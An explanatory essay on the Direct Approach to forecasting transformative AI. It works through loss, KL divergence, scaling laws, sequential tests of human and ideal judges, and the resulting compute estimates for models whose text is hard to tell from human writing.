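# Forecasting human-level AI from how hard a model's text is to tell from human text

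## What does a language model's loss measure, and why look for human-level ability in it?

The Direct Approach is a method for forecasting how much computing power would be enough to train an AI system that matches people at intellectual work, and when such a system might arrive as a result. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed it in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* while at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. They start from the error a language model makes in predicting text, which developers already track. The smaller that error, the harder the model's writing is to tell from human writing, and the more of it a judge has to read before deciding where it came from. Once the judge would need more text than a whole piece of work contains, Barnett and Besiroglu take the model to be at least as capable as the people whose work it imitates. They claim only an upper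 bound on the computing power needed. Training on that scale would be enough if their assumptions hold, but much less might also be enough.

### What the loss consists of

A language model processes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Given the text so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model over billions of these predictions so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

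The score for a single prediction, called surprisal, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the real token. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The score is 0 if the model gave the real token a probability of 100%, 0.69 nats if it gave 50%, and 4.6 nats if it gave 1%. The average score over a large body of real text is the cross-entropy loss.

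Take the words "The dog ate my", and suppose, with invented numbers, that only three continuations ever occur.

| Next token | Share in real text (p) | Model's probability (q) | Surprise if it comes (−ln q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| homework | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| dinner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| shoe | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.609 |

If the next word on the page is "homework", the model's loss on this prediction is 0.693 nats. Over many texts that open this way, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609, or 0.887 nats. Some people instead quote the perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. Here it is about 2.4, so the prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 2.4 equally likely tokens.

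No model can bring this loss down to zero, because the writers themselves vary. A model whose probabilities matched the real shares exactly would still average 0.802 nats, just as someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot call the next toss. That floor is the entropy of the text, H(p). What the model pays above it, 0.085 nats in the example, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the model from the real text:

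H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The loss equals the unpredictability of the text plus the model's own avoidable error. The ratio p/q inside the logarithm is also the factor by which a Bayesian who knows both distributions should multiply the odds of "real text" after seeing token x. The 0.085 nats of avoidable error are therefore also the average evidence, per token, that real text gives against the model as its source. The Direct Approach depends on this equality between the error that training tries to reduce and the evidence available to a judge.

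### Loss as a function of scale

For real language nobody knows p, so nobody can compute the two parts of the loss separately. What researchers can do is train many models of different sizes and see where the loss is heading. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues did so in their 2022 paper *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and Barnett and Besiroglu build on the formula that came out of it:

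L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, α and β are positive constants that the researchers fit to the results. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for a finite amount of data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain if both penalties were zero. A formula like this is called a scaling law, and similar power laws fit models of images and other kinds of data.

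The penalties shrink slowly. If both exponents were 0.3, ten times the parameters would halve the size penalty, and ten times the data would halve the data penalty. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so halving the whole gap between L and E would require a hundred times the compute, and halving it again would multiply the compute by another hundred.

Barnett and Besiroglu identify E with the entropy of text and the other two terms with the KL divergence. This holds only if an unlimited model with unlimited data would match the true distribution of text exactly, and any error in the fitted value of E becomes an error in the estimated divergence.

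### The search for a yardstick

The idea of forecasting human-level AI by extrapolating a performance curve predates the Direct Approach. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report, known as Bio Anchors, on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she split the problem into how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when anyone could afford that much. She considered extrapolating the performance of AI systems directly, but it was unclear which measure of performance to use, so she estimated the compute from biological comparisons instead. This left her estimate very uncertain. Her six biological anchors together give a distribution over compute that, as Barnett and Besiroglu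 point out, spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

A year later Barnett (2021), in *Forecasting progress in language models*, proposed perplexity as the measure. He based his target on the work of Claude Shannon, who in the early 1950s had people guess the next character of a text and estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Barnett collected record results from Papers With Code, a website that tracked benchmarks, fitted a straight line to the records on each benchmark, and calculated when the line would reach a chosen value between 0.4 and 0.8 bits. With a target of 0.6 and one of his two ways of fitting the line, the median date was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024, though on one benchmark the line did not reach the target until 2034. Changing the target moved the results by a few years at most.

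Barnett acknowledged several weaknesses, including that he had not estimated the entropy of the benchmarks' own texts and had no particular reason for fitting straight lines. The second weakness is more serious than it sounds, because a straight line reaches the entropy floor on a specific date and then continues below it, which is impossible, while a curve that follows the scaling law flattens out without ever reaching the floor.

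The term "human-level" was also confusing. Barnett applied it to a model whose KL divergence is zero, while granting that such a model would technically be superhuman. The entropy of text and people's skill at predicting it are different things, though easily confused. One contributor to the forum discussion *Where is human level on text prediction* explained why human skill might look like the natural target. Predicting text draws on logic, causal reasoning and knowledge of the world, so a model that predicts as well as people do should have learned those things about as well as people have.

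### How well people predict the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments that measured how well people predict the next token. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. In the first experiment, 60 people worked through passages of web text. At each step they typed the token they thought most likely to come next, then saw the real one. They made 18,530 guesses, and 29% were right. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, got 56% on the same data. (The team's first write-up, the post *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, reported 49% for GPT-3.) Even a model with 125 million parameters, small by the standards of the time, beat every participant. Practice helped little. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which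 took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the deficit arises because tokenizers split words in odd places. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that are whole words, 62% of the total, the deficit shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of the change came from tokenization and how much from a bias in the filter.

A single best guess is also not what a model trains for, so the second experiment went after human perplexity. No one can write down 50,000 probabilities, but people can compare two tokens. If h(x)/h(y) is the ratio of the probabilities that a person gives to a token x and to the true token y, then, because all the probabilities sum to one,

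h(y) = 1 / Σ h(x)/h(y)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. That would still mean 50,000 questions for each token. The researchers therefore drew the alternatives from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and reweighted the answers to correct for the way they had drawn them. Fifty-four people took part and chose among eleven levels of confidence, from 1% to 99%. Their estimated perplexity came out worse than that of GPT-2 small.

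The second result is less reliable than the first. It rests on the assumption that all participants share one probability distribution, and on only 120 pairs of context and true token. The scoring also penalizes poor calibration heavily, and some players found it hard to follow. Shlegeris and colleagues don't claim a precise figure for human perplexity, only reasonable evidence that it is high, and they allow that some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice.

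Commenters under the original post also objected that people call a Go program superhuman after comparing it with players who have trained for years, but nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens. The brain may be good at prediction in ways that people cannot draw on in a few hours of an unfamiliar game. Psycholinguistics offers some evidence that does not depend on any game. Oh and Linzen (2026) note that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read, and argue that the models now predict upcoming words much better than readers do.

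People wrote far better prose than GPT-2 despite this finding, which Shlegeris and colleagues explain by the difference between writing and prediction. A coherent writer needs only one good continuation, while a good predictor has to weigh every plausible one, down to the choice between synonyms and the frequency of rare names. Most of these details have no bearing on whether a text makes sense. On this evidence, GPT-2 small had roughly reached human skill at token prediction but could not keep an essay coherent, so forecasters can't treat a human-level prediction score as a sign of human-level reasoning.

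### From predictor to judge

Matthew Barnett replied in a comment on the Redwood post that a far better measure would be the perplexity at which a human judge can no longer reliably tell a long stretch of generated text from real text. He compared this to a robot that learns tennis by imitating human players. Most people would call the robot human-level when it plays as well as a human, whether or not it can predict an expert's next muscle movement. Later in the thread, he recast the proposal as a game in which people try to tell real articles from generated ones, and said there is a simple mathematical connection between predicting well and being hard to detect.

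Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a test which defines the target as "whatever humans write" makes the human writer unbeatable by definition. He doubted that he could pass it himself, since a judge who learned over time would spot the quirks of his style. Both points seem right, and they make the test a poor definition of human-level ability. They matter less for a forecast that needs only a sufficient condition, because a test that is harder than necessary still gives an upper bound, though a looser one.

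If no judge could ever tell a model's text from human text, however much they read, the model would have a KL divergence of zero and a loss of exactly E. Under the scaling law, reaching that loss takes infinite compute. But human brains are finite, and so is any report or computer program that a person writes. Human-level ability must therefore correspond to a loss a little above E. Barnett and Besiroglu give a four-step argument for how close to E the loss must get.

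1. **From compute to the loss gap.** The scaling law gives the lowest loss that a certain amount of training compute can buy. Subtracting E leaves the gap. This requires the law to hold far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.
2. **From the gap to a number of tokens.** The gap is the average evidence per token, so a smaller gap means a longer wait before an ideal judge, one who knows both distributions exactly, is confident. As Liu, in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, puts the relation, halving the reducible loss doubles the time the judge needs.
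3. **From tokens to indistinguishability.** Human judges miss much of the evidence and need more text than an ideal judge. If they need more than the task involves, say more than the length of a scientific paper, they cannot reliably tell the model's work from a person's.
4. **From indistinguishability to competence.** If the model's work were worse than the human work in some way that shows, a judge could use the flaw to identify it. Where judges find nothing to use, the model must be at least as competent as the people it imitates. The converse fails, since a program can play superb Go in a style no human would mistake for human. For this reason Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the method, describes its output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute.

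## How does a loss gap become the number of tokens a judge needs?

Barnett and Besiroglu convert the loss gap into a length of text by imagining a judge who reads a text one token at a time. The judge knows that either a person or the model wrote all of it, and stops after reaching a chosen level of confidence about which one did. The average number of tokens this takes is the model's k-performance relative to that judge. The measure also works for other tasks with a different unit. In Barnett and Besiroglu's example, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves relative to a grandmaster. Nearly all games end before move 250, so the grandmaster would seldom identify the program from a single game.

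The ideal judge is the easiest to analyse. *Now THIS is forecasting*, by Convergence Analysis, compares this judge to someone who has looked into two bags of marbles, one from a person and one from a machine, and must then say which bag a series of draws comes from. Marble draws are simpler than language because each is independent of the one before, so the derivation starts with them.

### The sequential test

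Suppose a judge sees a long list of completions of "The dog ate my", all from people or all from the model. With the same invented shares as before, each "homework" multiplies the odds of a human source by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, each "dinner" by 0.67, and each "shoe" by 0.5. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying odds, so the judge can instead add 0.336 nats to the log odds for each "homework", −0.405 for each "dinner" and −0.693 for each "shoe".

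The judge starts at even odds, so the running total starts at zero. A confidence of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or a total of ln 9 = 2.197 nats. The judge declares the source human when the total rises above +2.197, and declares it the model when the total falls below −2.197. Seven "homework"s in a row would be enough for a human verdict, and four "shoe"s for a model verdict. Most lists mix the words, so the total moves up and down, with a slight drift towards the correct verdict. Statisticians call this procedure the sequential probability ratio test and trace it to Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

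To find how long the judge reads on average, write the average total at the moment of stopping in two ways. Suppose that people wrote the list. A judge who stops at 90% confidence is right nine times in ten, so the total ends near +ln 9 in 90% of games and near −ln 9 in the other 10%. Its average is

0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats

The average total is also the average number of draws multiplied by the average evidence per draw, which is KL(p‖q). That step, called Wald's equation, is less obvious than it looks, because the judge decides when to stop by watching the total. It holds because the decision to take one more draw depends only on the draws already made, and so cannot favour any particular value of the next one. Writing K for the number of draws and setting the two expressions equal gives

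E[K] ≈ 0.8 × ln 9 / KL(p‖q) ≈ 1.76 / KL(p‖q)

For the dog and its dinner, with a divergence of 0.085 nats, the judge needs about 21 completions.

Barnett and Besiroglu reach the same relation, although several signs in their printed derivation are wrong. Coad derives it cleanly in a set of lecture notes, *Topics in the Design of Experiments* (2020). Coad also proves that for independent draws the formula is an exact lower limit on the average length of any test with those error rates, which matters for the forecast. The formula assumes that the running total stops exactly at the threshold, but it usually lands somewhat beyond, which can only add draws. For example, seven "homework"s make 2.36 nats, 0.16 more than the judge needs.

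Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* goes further, claiming that no method could distinguish model text from human text in less time. That is true on average, but in some games a lucky run of tokens can let the judge decide sooner.

### Seven tokens for Chinchilla

The gap for a real model comes from the scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues tested theirs by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants as printed in their paper, the two penalties are

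406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 0.247 nats

and 1.76 / 0.247 is about 7.1. An ideal judge would need roughly seven tokens, or five words, to reach 90% confidence. A stricter judge would not need much more.

| Confidence required | Threshold (nats) | Average evidence at stopping (nats) | Tokens for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.76 | 7.1 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.65 | 10.7 |
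| 99% | 4.60 | 4.50 | 18.3 |

The result is sensitive to the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found more precise values in comments in the source file of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. These values give a gap of 0.227 nats, at which a judge needs 7.7 tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues also refitted the law to data read off a published chart, and the refitted constants give 0.157 nats and 11.2 tokens. Nearly all of the change comes from the penalty for finite data, which falls from 0.163 to 0.075 nats, while the penalty for finite size stays close to 0.08. The new fit also has a higher irreducible loss, and the uncertainty in that constant needs separate treatment.

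The ideal judge needs so few tokens, whether seven or eleven, because it knows exactly how often people would continue any given passage with any given token, and exactly how often Chinchilla would. No person has that knowledge, and five words of fluent English from Chinchilla would not look machine-written to anyone. Barnett and Besiroglu note that people fall far short of the ideal judge, most visibly for weak models that it can identify from a handful of tokens.

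### From the ideal judge to a human one

Barnett and Besiroglu bridge the difference with one number, the slowdown factor. They assume that a human judge moves in the same direction as the ideal judge after every token, only less far:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(Bayes factor) / slowdown

The Bayes factor is the ratio p/q for the token just read. If each of a human judge's steps is a tenth of the ideal size, the judge needs about ten times as many, so the k-performance for a human is the ideal judge's figure multiplied by this slowdown.

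| Slowdown factor | Tokens to identify Chinchilla | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 11 |
| 10 | 70 | 50 |
| 50 | 360 | 270 |
| 250 | 1,800 | 1,300 |

They also consider a judge who weighs evidence correctly but notices only some of it. For example, someone looking at a generated image checks for visible artefacts, though a single pixel could in principle be strong evidence. If the judge notices each piece of evidence with a fixed probability, called the attending fraction, the average update per token is multiplied by that fraction. An attending fraction of 1/50 therefore has the same effect on the average update as a slowdown of 50.

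The two pictures give the same average update but describe different judges, although Barnett and Besiroglu treat them as interchangeable. A judge with an attending fraction of 1/10 who claims 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, and needs ten times as many tokens as the ideal judge. A judge with a slowdown of ten who claims 90% confidence has gathered evidence worth odds of 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, and is almost never wrong. This second judge also reads about 25% more tokens than the table shows, because the total ends at the correct threshold almost every time, which makes its average at stopping the full ln 9 rather than 0.8 × ln 9.

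This difference matters for an objection in Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, which is that people who update too slowly by a constant factor could notice this, estimate the factor and correct for it. The objection applies to the slow updater, who would see after a few dozen games that verdicts given at 90% confidence were almost always right, and could then stop sooner. It doesn't apply to the inattentive judge, who can't reweight evidence they never noticed. This makes the attending fraction the more defensible model, even though Barnett and Besiroglu use the slowdown for simplicity.

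Sempere suspects that people also misread evidence, counting some of it towards the wrong side, which would have a quite different effect. A judge who unknowingly misread tokens at random would still update by the full amount on each one, but sometimes in the wrong direction. This judge would stop not much later than the ideal judge, but often with the wrong verdict. To identify the model reliably, the judge would first have to learn to be less confident. Any experiment on human judges therefore has to record how often they are right as well as how soon they stop.

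Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a distribution for the slowdown factor with a median of 53.1, taken from an internal poll, and describes the factor as perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model. In his post, Barnett suggests a way to check one's own guess. Someone who trusts Chinchilla to reason coherently over the length of a tweet, but not a short blog post, would put the slowdown between 10 and 50. This check is quick but circular, because it estimates the slowdown from the length at which the model seems competent, while the method is supposed to infer competence from the length at which judges fail.

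The choice of slowdown also affects whether the method yields an upper bound. A higher slowdown makes any given model harder to tell from a human, so less compute seems sufficient. A safe upper bound on compute therefore requires a slowdown at the low end of the plausible range, rather than a median guess. The measurements of human judges discussed later are directly relevant to this choice.

### Tokens are not marbles

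Text differs from a bag of marbles because each token depends on the ones before it. The judge can still add up logarithms, but each one now compares the probability that human writers would continue the passage with this token to the probability that the model would. The sum is exactly the evidence from the whole text. However, Wald's equation in its simple form no longer applies, because the amount of evidence per token varies with the passage. Halfway through a stock phrase, for example, both human and model continuations may be nearly certain, so the next token will reveal almost nothing.

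Barnett and Besiroglu handle this by assuming that language is a stationary ergodic process. Stationary means that the statistics are the same at every position in a text. Ergodic means that an average over one sufficiently long text equals an average over all texts. Under these conditions, a theorem by Algoet and Cover (1988) guarantees that the average surprise per token on one long text converges to the cross-entropy. The evidence after *k* tokens is then close to *k* times the gap, as with marbles, and the same formula applies. Convergence Analysis also lists the condition that each word depends on a fixed number of preceding words, but the theorem holds without it.

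Barnett and Besiroglu admit that real language is not stationary and ergodic, but call the assumption a useful approximation. Its usefulness depends on the length of the text, because the theorem concerns the limit of infinitely long text. Chinchilla's ideal judge stops after seven tokens, and the first seven tokens of a document may not carry an average amount of evidence per token. The approximation is more likely to be accurate over the hundreds or thousands of tokens that a human judge might need.

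The formula can still fail over long stretches if documents differ from one another. Suppose a model has a gap of 0.05 nats on half of all documents, say routine news reports, and 0.45 nats on the other half. The average gap is 0.25 nats, so the formula gives seven tokens. But a judge needs about 35 tokens for a document in the first half and about four for one in the second, an average of nearly 20. The formula is therefore pessimistic about the model on average, which is harmless for an upper bound. A forecast about scientific papers, however, depends on the gap on those papers, which could be high even if the average gap over internet text is low.

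Sempere finds the assumption that language is ergodic otherwise respectable, but asks which collection of texts it applies to. If that collection includes everything people could write or will write, no training set contains it. He suggests that papers reporting new discoveries might be an exception.

A reader commenting on Barnett's post objected that people write in response to events, while a model has only the words. The commenter guessed that a formal treatment of this would violate stationarity or ergodicity, and that these assumptions bias the forecast towards earlier dates. For example, a model with a gap of zero would write news reports exactly as plausible as real ones. A judge who knows only how people write could not catch it, but one who knows what happened yesterday could, because the reports describe events that never took place. The derivation's ideal judge uses only the text,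 so a person with a search engine may do better. Barnett and Besiroglu allow their judge to have "various tools", but the mathematics does not cover a tool that brings in outside facts.

### Evidence from human text and evidence from model text

The loss gap is KL(p‖q), the average evidence per token when people wrote the text. But k-performance, as Barnett and Besiroglu define it, counts samples *from the model*. When the model is the source, the average evidence per token is

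KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)]

with the roles of the two distributions exchanged. Barnett and Besiroglu derive the stopping time for both cases, but the scaling law supplies only KL(p‖q).

This often makes little difference. In the dog example, the divergence is 0.085 nats one way and 0.092 the other, so a judge needs about 21 completions if people wrote them and 19 if the model did. But the two divergences can also differ greatly. For example, a model might emit a garbled token that no human would write with probability ε at each step, and otherwise match human writers perfectly. It gives each human token 1 − ε times the probability it should, so the loss gap is −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε. But KL(q‖p) is infinite, because a single garbled token proves that the model is the source.

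With ε at 1%, the gap is 0.01005 nats and the formula gives 175 tokens. The actual game goes as follows.

- If a person wrote the text, every token is a slight point in favour of a human source, and nothing ever counts against it. The total climbs steadily and passes ln 9 at token 219.
- If the model wrote it, the judge waits for a garbled token, which comes once in a hundred tokens on average. In 11% of games none comes within 219 tokens, and the judge wrongly declares the text human. The average game lasts 89 tokens.

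A forecaster who applied the formula directly would estimate this model's k-performance at twice its actual value on text the model generates. Low loss shows that a model gives enough probability to everything people write. It is much weaker evidence that the model avoids what people would never write, since putting a small probability on nonsense raises the loss by only about that amount. Generating long passages can make the problem worse, because the model continues from its own output and one error may lead to others. Whether this happens needs separate evidence.

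In this example, the formula fails if we use the other divergence, KL(q‖p), instead. That divergence is infinite, and dividing 1.76 by infinity gives zero tokens, when the true average is 89. The formula would fail even if the divergence were finite. If people wrote the garbled token once in a million tokens, KL(q‖p) would be 0.082 nats and the formula would give 21 tokens, but the judge would still wait about 89.

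Sempere objected to the assumption that the judge stops close to the threshold. It fails if a model's output is nearly indistinguishable from human work most of the time but occasionally contains a blatant sign of its origin, such as a malformed hand in a generated picture or an unnatural move in chess or Go. One such sign carries the judge far past 90% confidence. The average evidence per token is then high, but it is concentrated in rare signs that each provide much more evidence than the judge needs, and the judge spends most of the game waiting for one.

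Sempere did not expect this to introduce much error, and that seems right for the ideal judge. If the garbled tokens become half as frequent, the loss gap halves and the average wait doubles, as the formula predicts. Only the formula's constant changes, in this case by a factor of about two.

The slowdown factor also depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes, which is a more serious problem. A person would spot a garbled token as quickly as the ideal judge, so the slowdown is close to 1 for a model that makes this kind of mistake. It could be enormous for a model whose only fault is choosing "big" over "large" slightly too often. One constant can represent human judgment across all models only if their mistakes stay similar in kind as they become rarer.

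### A bound without ergodicity

A different proof avoids most of these difficulties because it addresses a more modest question: how much better than chance could any judge do with a fixed number of tokens, *k*? *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a bound for any two distributions of text, whatever network produced the model's. The judge sees the opening of a document that a person wrote, followed by *k* more tokens from either the same document or the model. The judge's advantage is how much more often they say "model" when the model wrote the continuation than when a person did. Deriving the bound takes four steps.

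1. For any given opening, the advantage cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions of continuations, which is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of continuations.
2. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the KL divergence.
3. By the chain rule, the KL divergence over a continuation of *k* tokens is the sum of *k* next-token divergences, each averaged over text that people wrote. These are exactly what the loss measures.
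4. Averaging over all the places where a continuation might begin, and using the fact that the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, leaves only the overall gap per token.

The result is

advantage ≤ √(*k* × gap / 2)

The argument doesn't require independence, stationarity or ergodicity. The judge can weigh the *k* tokens in any way, so the size of the steps and the risk of overshooting don't matter. Direction doesn't matter either. The gap comes from human text, but the bound also holds for continuations that the model writes, including any errors that follow from earlier ones within the *k* tokens.

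A judge who is right 90% of the time, on equal numbers of human and model continuations, has an advantage of 0.8. Putting this into the bound gives *k* ≥ 2 × 0.8² / gap, or

*k* ≥ 1.28 / gap

For Chinchilla, with the printed constants, that is 5.2 tokens, compared with 7.1 from the sequential test. For the model that garbles one token in a hundred, the bound is 127 tokens, and a direct calculation shows that a judge would really need 160. (The average of 89 for that model does not contradict this, because it came from a judge who could stop early and counted only the games in which the model was the source.)

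Pinsker's inequality is convenient but loose. If the judge errs equally often on human and model text, a tighter bound follows from the fact that a verdict can't carry more evidence than the text it is based on. A verdict that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of text carries 0.8 × ln 9 nats, so *k* × gap must be at least 1.76. This is the same constant as in the sequential test, but here it is a strict minimum for a judge who reads a fixed length, and it doesn't require the tokens to be independent.

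Cao and Vempala also prove something close to a converse. If a judge has an advantage *a* over *k* tokens, one can use that judge to improve the model, by lowering the probability of continuations that the judge identifies as the model's. The loss then falls by at least *a*²/(4*k*) nats per token. For large *k* this gain may be tiny. A judge who needed 1,000 tokens to reach 90% accuracy would guarantee an improvement of only 0.00016 nats per token.

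The bound guarantees little unless the gap is very small. An advantage can never exceed 1, so for Chinchilla the formula gives no useful limit after about eight tokens. To ensure that no judge could reach 90% accuracy over 5,000 tokens, a model would need a gap below 0.00026 nats, roughly a thousandth of Chinchilla's. Barnett and Besiroglu's estimates allow a larger gap because they include the slowdown factor. With a slowdown of 50, the sequential formula allows a gap of 0.018 nats over the same length, about 70 times larger. No theorem guarantees that this larger gap is small enough, which depends entirely on how much evidence real judges miss.

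## How is a token count turned into a compute requirement and a date?

To turn the ideal judge's token count into a date, forecasters first have to choose a slowdown factor and a length threshold. A model counts as human-level if a human judge needs at least the threshold number of tokens to tell its text from human text. Forecasters can then use the scaling law in reverse to find how much compute would produce such a model, and estimate when a developer could afford it.

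Epoch AI bases the threshold on the length of a scientific paper, because a model that could automate research would very likely be transformative. The average paper in 2014 was 8.4 pages long, or 5,600 tokens at 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token. The forecast uses a lognormal distribution of lengths instead of using this figure directly. The logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, with 80% of the probability between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. The median is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four papers, and more than three quarters of the probability is above the length of one average paper.

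The slowdown factor also follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch AI polled its own staff to get the distributions for both the slowdown and the threshold, and it calls these guesses highly speculative.

### Running the scaling law backwards

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. The loss is lowest when moving a little compute from one to the other would no longer help, which happens when

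α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the size penalty then makes up 45% of the loss gap and the data penalty 55%. If the developer always splits the compute this way, the gap shrinks as compute grows, according to

gap ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^(−0.154)

Since k-performance is inversely proportional to the gap, it grows as compute to the power 0.154. Doubling k-performance takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)), and multiplying it by ten takes about 3 million times the compute. The relationship between compute and k-performance, which Barnett and Besiroglu call linear, is a straight line on their chart only because both axes are logarithmic.

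Take a threshold of one paper and the median slowdown.

1. A human judge who needs 5,600 tokens, at a slowdown of 53.1, corresponds to an ideal judge who needs about 105.
2. For an ideal judge to need 105 tokens at 90% confidence, the gap must be 1.76/105, or 0.0167 nats. Chinchilla's is about fifteen times larger.
3. The best split gives a size penalty of 0.00753 nats and a data penalty of 0.00914.
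4. Solving each penalty for its own variable gives N = (406.4/0.00753)^(1/0.34), or 8.3 × 10¹³ parameters, and D = (410.7/0.00914)^(1/0.28), or 4.1 × 10¹⁶ tokens.
5. The training compute, 6 × N × D, comes to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, short for floating-point operations.

The same steps with the median threshold of 21,000 tokens give about 10³⁵ FLOP. That is more than 5,000 times as much compute for a threshold less than four times as long.

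| | Chinchilla | Threshold of 5,600 tokens | Threshold of 21,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a human judge needs (slowdown 53.1) | 380 | 5,600 | 21,000 |
| Loss gap (nats) | 0.247 | 0.0167 | 0.0044 |
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Training tokens | 1.4 × 10¹² | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 1.1 × 10³⁵ |

These amounts assume the algorithms of 2022. Better algorithms would reduce them, and the forecast allows for that separately. But the forecast sets no limit on data, and even the smaller of the two hypothetical models would need 30,000 times as many tokens as Chinchilla. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Barnett argues that data is unlikely to hold back general progress. He cites an estimate that low-quality internet text could sustain the growth of training sets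 until at least 2030, and suggests that developers could also generate synthetic text or train on images and video. His argument covers the coming years and doesn't show that anyone could find 10¹⁶ useful tokens.

### How wide the estimate is

The threshold and the slowdown affect the compute requirement only through their ratio, so halving the slowdown has the same effect as doubling the threshold. At the medians the ratio is about 400, so the central forecast amounts to predicting that AI will be transformative once an ideal judge needs about 400 tokens to identify it, compared with seven for Chinchilla.

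Under the scaling law, a tenfold error in this ratio becomes an error of 6.5 orders of magnitude in the compute requirement. If the two polled distributions are independent, they alone give an 80% interval for the requirement of about 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. That is hardly narrower than the range for which Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Bio Anchors. Their approach has the advantage that experiments on human judges could narrow the interval by several orders of magnitude, whereas it is hard to think of an experiment that would do the same for a comparison with evolution.

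Epoch AI also treats the constants of the scaling law as uncertain, and gives each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. Lowering both exponents by 0.05 raises the compute for a one-paper threshold from 2 × 10³¹ to 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP, and raising both reduces it to 10²⁷. Much of this range is implausible, because the constants can't vary separately and still fit the models that researchers have trained. If A and B stayed the same, the lower exponents would put Chinchilla's own gap at 0.95 nats and the higher ones at 0.06, compared with 0.25 from the fitted law. A different α therefore needs a different A to compensate. Epoch AI describes no such link between the constants, and sampling them independently would exaggerate the uncertainty.

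Sources also differ on the value of A. Epoch AI gives 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4 and Convergence Analysis lists 406 for the same law. The 306 looks like a typing error, and it would matter little even if the code behind the forecast used it. The compute needed for a given gap is proportional to A^(1/α), so a value of 306 would lower the requirement by a factor of 2.3, about a third of an order of magnitude.

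### Two adjustments to the requirement

The polled inputs put some probability on compute requirements that developers had already met. By 2023 the largest training run had used about 10²⁵ FLOP, and transformative AI had not arrived. Barnett and Besiroglu reject simply deleting the probability below 10²⁵ FLOP and scaling up the rest, because the distribution would then jump from zero to a substantial value at that point. Anyone who saw 10²⁵ FLOP fall well short would also doubt that slightly more would be enough.

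Epoch AI instead treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random event whose rate depends on how much compute developers use. If the requirement is T and developers train with C, the rate is (C/T)^0.3 per year, so a year of training at scale T has a 63% chance of producing transformative AI. To represent training so far, Epoch AI uses eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one year at 10²⁵. It then lowers the probability of each possible requirement according to how surprising the absence of transformative AI would be if that requirement were correct.

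| Requirement (FLOP) | Chance of no transformative AI so far |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.2% |
| 10²⁵ | 22% |
| 10²⁷ | 68% |
| 10³⁰ | 95% |
| 10³⁵ | 99.8% |

When applied only to the two polled inputs, this update removes about 12% of the probability and raises the median requirement by about one order of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that they have no principled method for the update, and the exponent of 0.3 only controls how smooth it is. The update is also inconsistent with the rest of the forecast, which treats transformative AI as certain to arrive as soon as compute exceeds the requirement.

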